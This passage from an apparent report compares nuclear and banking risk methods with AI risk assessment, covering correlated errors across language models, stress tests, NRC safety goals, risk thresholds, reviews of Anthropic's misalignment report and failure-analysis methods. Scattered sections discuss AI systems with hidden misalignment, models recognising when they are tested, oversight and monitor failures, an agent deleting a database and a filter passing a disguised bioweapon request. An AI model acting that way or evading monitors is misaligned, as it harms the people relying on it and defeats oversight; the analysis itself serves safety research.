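| Exposure | Blast radius | Partly | Unused permissions can become active in an attack |
| Single-factor model | Shared attack or flaw | Yes | |
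| Reverse stress test | Search for causes of a catastrophe | Yes, and it matters more | |
| Diversification | Many agents | Fails | A shared model makes them fail together |
| Capital | Safeguards | No | Harms are irreversible and have no common unit |
| Crisis scenarios | Range of possible attackers | In a different form | The limit is the attacker's cost, not how plausible the scenario is |

Most of the entries that carry over fully are about how to organise the work. Almost every quantity an analyst would have to estimate carries over only partly. The main exception is the single-factor model, and researchers can test its fit by giving many language models the same questions.

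### Whether different models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared errors more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies, so shared errors may become more common as models improve.

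The researchers also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each interview the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the employers had ranked people independently and at random. Some of the difference is legitimate, because a poorly qualified applicant should rank low everywhere.

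Companies that use one model to check another often choose models from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much this helps with 15 open models. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both accept the same false claim is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

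Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share rose slightly under another method of reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity. In the formula, shared errors depend on each model's error rate as well as on the correlation. If both models accept 20% of false claims, cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and cutting each model's error rate to 15% reduces them to 6.8%. Choosing a more accurate checker can therefore reduce shared errors more than choosing a less similar one.

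Adding more models has limited value for the same reason. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models graded 1,000 items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The number of independent votes they were worth is

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

With the same correlation, a thousand models would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't show which one.

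*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested the single-factor model by fitting it to the errors of 67 language models from 21 providers. On a set of maths problems, the best-fitting correlation between pairs of language models was 0.78, far above the 0.12 to 0.24 that regulators use for companies. In the credit model, a 1% default probability and a correlation of 0.78 would mean that about 80% of borrowers default in a one-in-a-thousand year.

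Even that correlation was too low to explain how often all the models failed together. The single-factor model predicted that all 67 would be wrong on 2.1% of the problems, but they were all wrong on 5.2%. That was only 17 problems out of 330, and the 90% interval for the ratio of observed to predicted failures runs from 1.7 to 3.4. Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of the 17. Still, a similar excess appeared on programming problems, and the gap grew as Chen added models.

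Pairwise correlations don't fully determine how often a whole group fails. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and any two of them are both wrong on a quarter. All three could be wrong together on anywhere from none to a quarter of the questions. An analyst therefore has to measure directly how often all safeguards fail at once. Chen's results suggest adding a separate probability for shared causes, as the beta-factor model does for reactors.

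The format of a test can hide failures that all models share. On each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was right, perhaps because some guessed correctly. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 such questions, there were 10 that every model tested got wrong.

These studies support the claim that different models share weaknesses, but they measure errors on ordinary questions, not how often a faulty update or an attack would make many deployed agents cause harm on the same day. Wrong exam answers might be more or less correlated across models than failures under attack, and either correlation should be checked before anyone uses it in a formula like those used to set bank capital requirements.

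### Stress tests

A stress test estimates what a bank would lose in a particular crisis, without estimating how likely that crisis is. In the United States, the Federal Reserve publishes a severe but plausible scenario, such as a recession in which unemployment reaches 10% and share prices halve. The Fed then projects the large banks' losses and income over just over two years and checks whether enough capital would remain. If a bank starts with capital equal to 12% of its risk-weighted assets, loses 9% and earns 3%, it ends with 6%, above the basic minimum of 4.5%. The first such test, in 2009, covered 19 banking companies and found that ten of them needed a total of $75 billion in new capital.

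A stress test can miss risks that its scenario leaves out. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. The main US stress scenarios of the two previous years had assumed a recession with very low interest rates.

In a reverse stress test, analysts assume a failure and work out what could cause it. A bank might start from being unable to repay depositors and find that it depends on a few thousand customers who talk to one another and on bonds that lose value when rates rise. Analysts also reason backward from a failure when they build a fault tree, but the aim here is to find a believable way to fail, whether or not anyone can give it a probability.

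Nagaraj and Lee applied both kinds of test to their simulated agents. They kept the safeguards fixed and worsened one condition at a time. Raising the per-step chance of a harmful action by half broke almost every limit. Raising the correlation between sessions from 0.55 to 0.80 broke none, because the limits applied to one session at a time. When they moderately worsened all the conditions together, the results exceeded every limit, by factors of 1.5 to 2.3. Tests of single agents therefore cannot detect the risk of many failing together, but the inputs were invented, so the exercise cannot measure how large that risk is.

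Their reverse test starts with the number of irreversible disasters a company would face. In the simulation, the chance of such a disaster with human review was 6.6 in 10,000 per session. That meets their limit of 1 in 1,000, but at a million sessions a year it means 660 disasters a year. A company that wanted no more than one per century would need a probability of 1 in 100 million per session, which tests of the agent alone could hardly confirm.

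Of the AI tests in everyday use, red-teaming, in which specialists try to make a model misbehave, is the closest to a bank stress test. Both create bad conditions on purpose. But red-teaming usually examines one model, while a bank stress test applies the same scenario to many institutions and checks whether each has the resources to survive.

A stress test of a whole economy would first require deciding whose failures matter. EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that this threshold could miss a smaller model that critical infrastructure depends on. They argue that research on financial crises focuses more on how institutions interact than on what any one of them can do. They also distinguish the failure of one widely used model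 from the correlated failure of several.

Regulators might ask hospitals, banks and power companies how they would operate if a leading model were unavailable for three days, and then if it gave subtly wrong answers for a week before anyone noticed. The regulators would have to compare the replies, because a backup plan that works for one hospital may fail if a thousand organisations switch to the same second provider at once. Studies of shared errors suggest that a second model would be much more useful during an outage than when the first model is subtly wrong, since it may give some of the same wrong answers.

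## How much risk is acceptable

Deciding whether to run a reactor or release an AI model requires a limit on acceptable risk as well as an estimate of the risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that risk management standards place the choice of limit in the planning stage, before the analysis. An organisation that chooses its limit afterwards can set it just above the risk its analysts estimated.

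### The US nuclear safety goals

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of the public but leaves regulators to decide what that means. For decades they relied on cautious design rules and, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, did not directly address how safe is safe enough. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, an advisory committee drew up trial limits. It based those for cancer deaths on a comparison with coal-fired plants, whose pollution would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated. It proposed that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 cancer deaths for the same output, and should aim for fewer than two.

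The NRC adopted its final safety goals in 1986. A nuclear plant should add no significant risk to anyone's life or health, and the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity. Two numerical objectives support these goals:

- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
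- For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

Other accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the first objective works out to a risk of 1 in 2 million a year. To check whether a plant meets it, an analyst has to model weather, evacuation and radiation doses. The NRC therefore also uses limits for earlier stages of an accident, which are easier to estimate.

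| Event | Limit |
|---|---|
| Core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| Failure of the containment building, once the core is damaged | 1 in 10 |
| Large early release | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year |
| Prompt death of an average person within a mile | 1 in 2 million per year |

In a large early release, a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can leave. The limit for such releases is the product of the two limits above it. A plant at that limit would still meet the objective for prompt deaths if each release gave the average neighbour less than a 1-in-20 chance of dying.

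The 1986 policy also proposed a limit of 1 in a million for any large release. NRC staff spent years trying to define "large", but gave up in 1993 after concluding that under any definition the limit would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was meant to represent.

### Why the goals are not pass marks

In 1990 the NRC's commissioners decided that PRA results were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. Suppose analysts estimate one plant's core damage frequency at 0.9 in 10,000 per year and another's at 1.1 in 10,000. The plants are on opposite sides of the 1 in 10,000 limit, but if each estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, the analysts can't tell which plant is safer. To get a licence, an operator must instead comply with detailed rules on design, equipment and testing. The NRC uses its safety goals to judge whether those rules make plants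 as a group safe enough.

The policy was not a regulation, but the NRC notes that it influenced later decisions, especially about backfits, which are safety improvements to existing plants. The NRC can require a backfit that goes beyond adequate protection only if it would substantially increase safety and justify its cost. A cut in core damage frequency of at least 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year clearly counts as substantial. Smaller cuts may also qualify, depending partly on how likely the containment is to fail.

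Operators can also ask the NRC to relax a requirement, for example to let them test a pump less often. Under the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998, the increase in risk that the agency will consider depends on the plant's total risk. An increase in core damage frequency of less than 1 in a million per year is normally small enough. An increase between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 per year is acceptable only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 per year, and the NRC normally rejects anything larger. However low the risk estimate, the operator must also show that the plant still complies with the regulations and keeps its safety margins and several layers of protection.

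The numerical objectives cover only deaths. Radiation from the Fukushima accident killed nobody promptly, but the accident forced more than 100,000 people from their homes, and neither objective includes that loss. The limits also apply to each reactor separately. If all of the world's roughly 400 reactors were exactly at the core damage limit, we would expect one core damage accident about every 25 years.

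### Risk thresholds and tiers for AI

Most AI companies decide when to add safeguards by testing whether a model has reached certain capability thresholds. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compare these with risk thresholds, which are limits on the risk itself. For example, a risk threshold might be that an AI system must not raise the chance of a cyberattack of a given size by more than a set number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. They consider regulators ultimately the most legitimate body to decide how much risk is acceptable.

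Righetti's model of attacks with engineered viruses can illustrate how to convert a risk limit into a capability threshold. Suppose a regulator will accept an increase of 0.4 percentage points in the yearly chance of an epidemic. With Righetti's values for science and engineering graduates after AI crosses the thresholds, each additional 1 in 100 graduates who could make a virus adds about 0.08 points. The capability threshold would then be an additional 5 in 100 graduates. If capable people were ten times as likely to attempt an attack, the same limit would allow only an additional 1 in 200. The laboratory trial with 153 novices was too small to distinguish either increase in capability from no effect.

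In 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought specialists together to work towards a common standard. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) proposes sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm, with safeguards chosen in advance for each tier. In its example, an 85% chance of minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of minor harm and a 5% chance of serious harm might both be unacceptable. Developers would reassess each system repeatedly, from before training until after release.

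They recommend numerical tiers where analysts can make usable estimates. They think cyberattacks are a good candidate because organisations already report many incidents, and because AI will probably cause minor harm there before major harm. For loss of control, the possible outcomes vary so much that severity is hard to estimate, so developers would use scenarios instead, with a full disaster as the top tier and partial signs of it as lower tiers. Developers would use capabilities alone only if scenarios failed too.

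Koessler and colleagues would make capability thresholds the main basis for decisions, while the Oxford group treats them as a last resort. SaferAI's results support relying on capabilities for now. Even for cyberattacks, estimates from its human and simulated experts sometimes differed more than tenfold, which could easily move a system into a different tier. But a capability threshold avoids this problem only in day-to-day use, because someone still has to decide which capability is too dangerous.

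Caputo and colleagues also observe that, without regulation, AI companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, although society bears the combined risk from all of them. The researchers suggest surveys of affected people, or studies of the risks people already accept, as starting points for a public decision.

### The Compton constant

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that humans will lose control of a highly advanced AI. The name refers to Arthur Compton, a leader of the US atomic bomb project. Before the first test, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to a 1959 article by the writer Pearl Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about 3 in a million. Tegmark argues that companies should publish a percentage instead of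 saying they feel confident. He also argues that if several companies' figures agreed, this could create the political will for international safety rules.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Tegmark and three colleagues, had already estimated one possible input, the rate at which weaker AI systems successfully oversee a stronger one. It used four games, including a debate and a search for hidden flaws in code, and rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. At a gap of 400 points, the stronger chess player would score about 91%. At the same gap, the estimated success rate for oversight was 52% in the debate and 9% to 14% in the other three games, even with a chain of overseers of increasing ability.

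Tegmark has put the Compton constant above 90%, a figure the games can't establish. An oversight failure like those in the games would lead to a loss of control only if a real system tried to escape human control and no other safeguard stopped it, and both probabilities are unknown.

For the atomic bomb calculation, physicists could use known laws to compare how fast burning nitrogen would release energy with how fast that energy would escape. No comparable theory exists for calculating whether an AI system will stay under control. Hans Bethe, who worked on the atomic bomb problem, later said there had never been any chance of igniting the atmosphere, so the 3 in a million figure is better understood as a limit on acceptable risk than as an estimate.

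### What current rules require

The table compares the main legal requirements for developers of the most capable models.

| Rule | Size of harm | What developers must assess | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | No figure | Probability and severity of each systemic risk | Voluntary, but the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law since August |
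| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk, using the company's own thresholds | In force since January |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's, after amendments | Similar to California's | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |

None of the three sets an acceptable probability. The two state laws set a size of loss, which is a point on the horizontal axis of the exceedance curve, but no maximum height for the curve at that point. SB 53 covers risks that are "foreseeable and material". It doesn't specify whether a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of killing 50 people is material, and it leaves the methods for calculating that chance largely undefined, as Jackson and colleagues note.

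The EU Code comes closest to requiring a numerical estimate. Its signatories must model how each systemic risk could lead to harm and then estimate the probability and severity. But they may express the result in words, such as "moderate", or as a range of percentages and financial losses. They must also define risk tiers based on capabilities, and may add risk estimates to those tiers. Finally, they must explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. Two companies could comply while accepting very different levels of risk.

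### Anthropic's "low" rating

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a detailed argument that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Misaligned here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument has eight main claims, including:

- Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as being able to act against the company without being noticed.
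- The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
- Severe hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely.
- If such misalignment exists, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.
- The company has considered enough of the ways in which harm could occur.

The safeguards are weakest against general hidden misalignment, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic supports that claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to cause problems, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It considers the experiments and the training review enough to conclude only that hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

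Like a reactor's safeguards, these four kinds of evidence could all fail for the same reason. Suppose that if a model were severely misaligned, each kind would still look equally reassuring 30% of the time. If these errors were independent, all four would occur together 0.8% of the time. If they shared a cause, such as the model's ability to recognise when it is being tested, they could occur together up to 30% of the time. Anthropic lists the possibility that it has underestimated this ability as a limitation of its argument.

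In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave much less weight to alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

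How long a "low" risk rating stays valid depends on the reason for it. If the risk is low because a model's training gave it reliable aims, a more capable model trained the same way might also be safe. If the risk is low because the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the rating could be outdated by the next release.

Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during its checks.

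In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but disputed parts of Anthropic's reasoning. In May, METR accepted the conclusion of an earlier report on automated AI research but found the evidence inadequate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of July 15, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning threshold should trigger action before the risk becomes high.

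Verbal ratings make changes in risk hard to interpret. When Anthropic raised its rating for alignment risk from "very low" to "low", outsiders could not tell from the words whether the estimated risk had increased by half or tenfold. Organisations that define such terms also disagree on their meaning. US intelligence agencies use "very unlikely" for probabilities of 5% to 20%, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses it for 0% to 10%.

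### For and against numerical limits

Numbers would let regulators compare and add up risks. Suppose ten AI developers each have a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. Each might call its own risk low, but if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years is almost 10%. A regulator could also ask why an AI company should be allowed a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing millions, when the NRC applies the same figure to core damage, which usually kills far fewer people.

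A numerical limit also makes it easier to treat companies consistently and to locate disagreements. Someone who disputes a "low" rating may not know which assumption to challenge, but with a calculation they can change one input and see whether the result still meets the limit. In 1987, the NRC's advisory committee acknowledged a "fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk", but similarly argued that safety goals and PRA would lead regulators and industry to make more balanced and consistent decisions.

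Opponents can reply that nobody could verify compliance. By the rule of three, it would take about 30,000 reactor-years without core damage to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The world's reactors have run for only about 20,000 reactor-years and have had several accidents, so their operating record can't verify compliance with the nuclear limit either. But nuclear analysts can at least check many of the component failure rates behind their estimates against records, which don't exist for some of the most influential inputs to AI risk estimates.

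Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field is not yet ready for standards on loss of control, and that companies' current safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra therefore recommends that outside investigators concentrate on producing evidence and publish enough of it for other scientists to reach their own conclusions. This is a good argument against making a company's risk estimate a condition of release today, but a weaker one against publishing estimates, because a published calculation would show investigators which evidence is missing.

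A binding limit would also give analysts a reason to choose favourable inputs if their company could release a profitable AI model only when the estimated risk was below 1 in 10,000. If the estimate is the product of six probabilities, reducing each by a third lowers it more than tenfold, even though each change may look reasonable. Estimates can differ widely even within one organisation. After the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that NASA engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA ultimately lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

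Independent analysts would reduce this pressure, but they would still have to estimate the same unknown inputs. A wrong estimate of total risk does less harm in nuclear regulation because a plant must also follow detailed engineering rules, however low its estimated risk. AI developers have far fewer such rules, so regulators would rely more on a limit on total risk, even though the evidence for the estimates would be weaker. Regulators could start by limiting things that developers can measure, such as the share of planted harmful commands that an agent's monitors miss. They could also require companies to publish their estimates of total risk, but not set a maximum for them.

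## Missing scenarios and errors in the model

An estimate of total risk can be far too low even if every number in it is accurate. Analysts may have left out the scenario that eventually happens, or made a mistake in the reasoning that connects the numbers. Better data on individual components, such as pumps, filters or monitors, will not fix either problem.

### The tsunami at Fukushima

A risk model adds up only the scenarios that its makers listed. The Fukushima Daiichi plant lost grid power in the earthquake of March 2011 and its emergency generators in the tsunami that followed. Analysts already knew how dangerous it was to lose both, which is called a station blackout, but the operator had prepared the plant for waves about 6 metres high, and the tsunami reached about 14 metres.

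The example plant with two emergency generators shows how much one omission can matter. Its calculated rate of core damage was once in 1.7 million reactor-years. Suppose the analysts overlooked a flood that comes once in 1,000 years and knocks out grid power and both generators. If engineers then fail to restore power 1 time in 10, as in the original example, the flood alone causes core damage once in 10,000 years, about 170 times the calculated rate.

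Some scenarios are missing because people dismissed them. In 2008, engineers at the company operating Fukushima Daiichi calculated that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres at the site, but the company had not strengthened its defences by 2011. *Disowning Fukushima* (Downer, 2013) describes how regulators in the 1960s and 1970s came to use probabilities to separate "credible" accidents from "hypothetical" ones. Farmer had proposed risk analysis to avoid that kind of distinction.

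People also fail to prepare for accidents they have ruled out. According to Downer, workers at Fukushima borrowed flashlights from nearby homes to read the gauges. Their radiation meters maxed out far below the levels a meltdown can produce, and the emergency plans did not mention cooling the core with seawater. The plant's six reactors stood close together, so fallout from the first explosion hampered work on the others. Analyzing one reactor at a time would miss this effect.

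The problem is worse for AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) argues that a complete and stable list of accidents is extremely difficult to write for general-purpose models, because they have countless uses and can gain unexpected abilities. Even for reactors, which are far more familiar, the NRC's models missed many precursors. Searching harder can also make a result less certain, as when an analyst discovers a new way for a system to fail, an example from the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). The range of estimates then widens, but it reflects the actual uncertainty better than the narrower range did.

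### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

where P(*X* | *A*) is the probability of *X* if *A* is true.

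Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe if it does. The first term of the formula is just under one in a billion and the second is one in a million, so the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. The table keeps the reader's two assumptions and varies the report's calculated risk.

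| Calculated risk | Overall risk | Share due to a possible flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in a million | almost 100% |

The last row is a real case. Critics feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in spoken remarks, put the probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰, which is more confidence than anyone can have in an argument.

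A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite hospital studies in which staff got the dose wrong in 1% to 2% of cases. Risk analysts have more time to check their work, so these comparisons are loose, but they still make an error rate of one in a billion hard to believe.

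Errors can enter through the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet's interior. The designers of a 1954 nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out one reaction, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. The epidemic study by Marani and colleagues had a mistake in its computer code.

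Long arguments are especially vulnerable to error. A safety analysis for an earlier collider in New York put the risk of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion a year, but its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the argument relied on the Earth's survival without allowing for the fact that nobody would be alive to observe the alternative. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than 1 in a trillion a year. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the formula needs a separate probability of catastrophe if the argument fails.

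The risk of disaster given a flaw is the hardest probability to estimate, so Ord and colleagues also worked backwards from a limit. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the Large Hadron Collider, the chance of destroying a world of 6.5 billion people must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low.

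One objection is that a flaw in the model could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues reply that when the calculated risk is almost zero, practically any alternative is higher. This reply does not apply to large estimates, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that claimed probabilities of AI disaster are "very far from tiny". The bow-tie model, for example, gives a 12.8% chance of losing control. With an even chance that the model's structure is wrong, the overall figure falls to 7% if the risk in that case is 1%, and rises to 36% if it is 60%. The argument is therefore most useful against claims of extreme safety, such as a calculation that multiplies the failure rates of several AI safeguards to get 1 in 100 million.

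Independent arguments can reduce the problem. The collider's safety analysis argued first that black holes would evaporate almost at once. Second, it argued that any that did not evaporate would probably keep their electric charge, in which case those created by cosmic rays would already have caused visible damage. Third, it argued that even stable, uncharged black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail would be 1 in a billion. Arguments that rely on the same physics are less independent, as are two AI monitors built on the same model.

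### What survives if the total is wrong

Downer doubts that experts can calculate a reactor's chance of catastrophe. One reason is the record of core damage, but some specialists objected before there was much of a record. Brookhaven National Laboratory was the preferred contractor for the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, but it considered predicting such probabilities from so little data "charlatanism" and lost the job. Downer reports that regulators turned to estimating likelihood partly because their earlier studies of consequences had been politically damaging.

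Downer argues that governments therefore plan for plane crashes, which they expect now and then, but treat meltdowns as too unlikely to need serious preparation. In the United States, training in the guidelines for severe reactor accidents was voluntary at the time of the Fukushima accident. This is a strong argument against using a low estimate of total risk as a reason not to plan for failure.

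Defenders of risk models can reply that a model can be useful even if its total is wrong. In the two-generator example, a battery that starts both generators accounted for 86% of the risk of losing emergency power. If the grid fails ten times as often as the analysts assumed, the total is ten times too low, but the battery's share is unchanged. Analysts can also discover that both generators depend on one battery without estimating any probabilities. Touzet and colleagues similarly recommend using fault trees to find the smallest combinations of failures that lead to disaster, so that analysts know where to concentrate their effort.

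Rankings are less reliable than findings of such weak points. The National Academies observe that analysts generally need an absolute risk before they can calculate a relative one. An error that affects every scenario equally doesn't change a ranking, but omitting the largest scenario does. Once the analysts add the overlooked flood, the battery accounts for only about 0.5% of core damage, and a second battery is worth much less than moving a generator to higher ground.

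### Catastrophe stories and insurance underwriters

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to find missing scenarios and quantify them. One group writes detailed stories of AI catastrophes. Underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, then estimate how often each catastrophe would happen and how much it would cost.

The idea extends an exercise by the US Treasury, which asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb in Atlanta. The Treasury specified the street corner, the explosive, the amount of radioactive caesium and the wind, but did not ask how likely the attack was. *Dark Speculation* adds that question, which is harder to answer.

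Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Each new story moves one from the last group to the second. The running estimate of yearly loss is

(frequency × average loss of observed events) + (frequency × average loss of imagined events)

Suppose observed AI accidents happen once in five years and cost $50 million each, an average of $10 million a year. Underwriters judge that an imagined attack would happen once in 500 years and cost $20 billion, which adds $40 million a year. An analyst without the stories might still think of some such attacks. If they include a quarter of the imagined risk, their total estimate is $20 million a year instead of $50 million. The writers should continue as long as another story is worth more than it costs to write and assess.

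The advantage over the second analyst depends on the underwriters' loss estimates being right on average. The model allows for random errors in these estimates but assumes that the errors cancel out, and there are no insurance claims to check the estimates against.

Separating the story writers from the underwriters is meant to keep a frightening story from raising the probability assigned to it. The underwriters can examine each step sceptically and give the story a frequency close to zero. In the model, this improves the estimate if they correct their figures strongly enough as the stories become more extreme. If they share the writers' anxiety, a single story could push the estimate over the limit at which a regulator bans a system. Someone who had never heard the story might avoid that mistake. Separation alone does not give underwriters the knowledge to judge AI risks.

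The level of detail in a scenario creates another difficulty. Specifying an exact location makes the damage from a bomb easier to estimate, but the probability of a bomb at that street corner on a particular morning is close to zero. Underwriters need the frequency of all similar attacks, so someone has to define which attacks are similar without counting the same attack under two scenarios.

*Dark Speculation* is a theoretical paper and reports no trial of its procedure. The procedure could show how much overlooked scenarios would change an estimate, which a reverse stress test does not do, but it does not quantify scenarios that remain unimagined. Carpenter and colleagues warn that attackers could learn from published stories, and that a misaligned AI system might choose actions that nobody had written about. They suggest keeping some stories secret.

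### Ranges instead of single figures

If a single figure suggests too much precision, analysts can give a range. The National Academies describe engineer Martin Hellman's method for estimating the risk of nuclear war. Hellman starts with limits that are clearly too high and too low, such as 1% a day and 1 in a million a year. At 1% a day, the chance of getting through a year without a war would be under 3%. Hellman then moves each limit inwards by a factor of ten at a time until it is no longer easy to rule out, and arrives at roughly 1% a year. The National Academies consider the method worth investigating but say it has "not yet been widely tested".

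The likelihood levels in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* are also ranges, so assessors can say roughly how large a risk is without giving a more precise figure than they can support. Even a wide range can be enough for a decision. If analysts put a yearly risk between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, every value in that range exceeds a limit of 1 in a million, but they can't tell whether the risk exceeds a limit of 1 in 10,000.

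A range of risk estimates depends on the argument that produced it and can be too narrow, as critics of the Reactor Safety Study found. If a scenario is missing, the true risk may lie outside the range.

### Unsafe control actions

Other methods do not use probabilities. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of a system and what information each controller gets back, then ask how each control action could cause harm. The table applies the method's four standard questions to a monitor that can pause an AI agent working on a company's database.

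| Problem with the action | Example |
|---|---|
| It does not happen | The monitor does not pause an agent that is about to delete the database |
| It happens when it is unsafe | The monitor pauses an agent halfway through moving data, and both copies are incomplete |
| It comes at the wrong time | The monitor pauses the agent after the deletion has started |
| It ends too soon | The agent resumes before anyone has reviewed the command |

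In the second example, the monitor and the agent may both work as intended, so a fault tree that covers only broken parts could miss the accident. Touzet and colleagues describe a case in which an automated filter approves a disguised request for dangerous biological instructions and the human who could overrule it responds too late. The analysis leads to a requirement, such as holding certain answers until a person approves them.

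STPA helps engineers identify which interactions they must prevent. It does not show how often those interactions would occur or which to fix first, and it covers only the connections in the engineers' diagram of the system. OpenAI's diagram for the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in would have shown no connection between agents, because the company believed it had isolated them.

### Fixed design requirements

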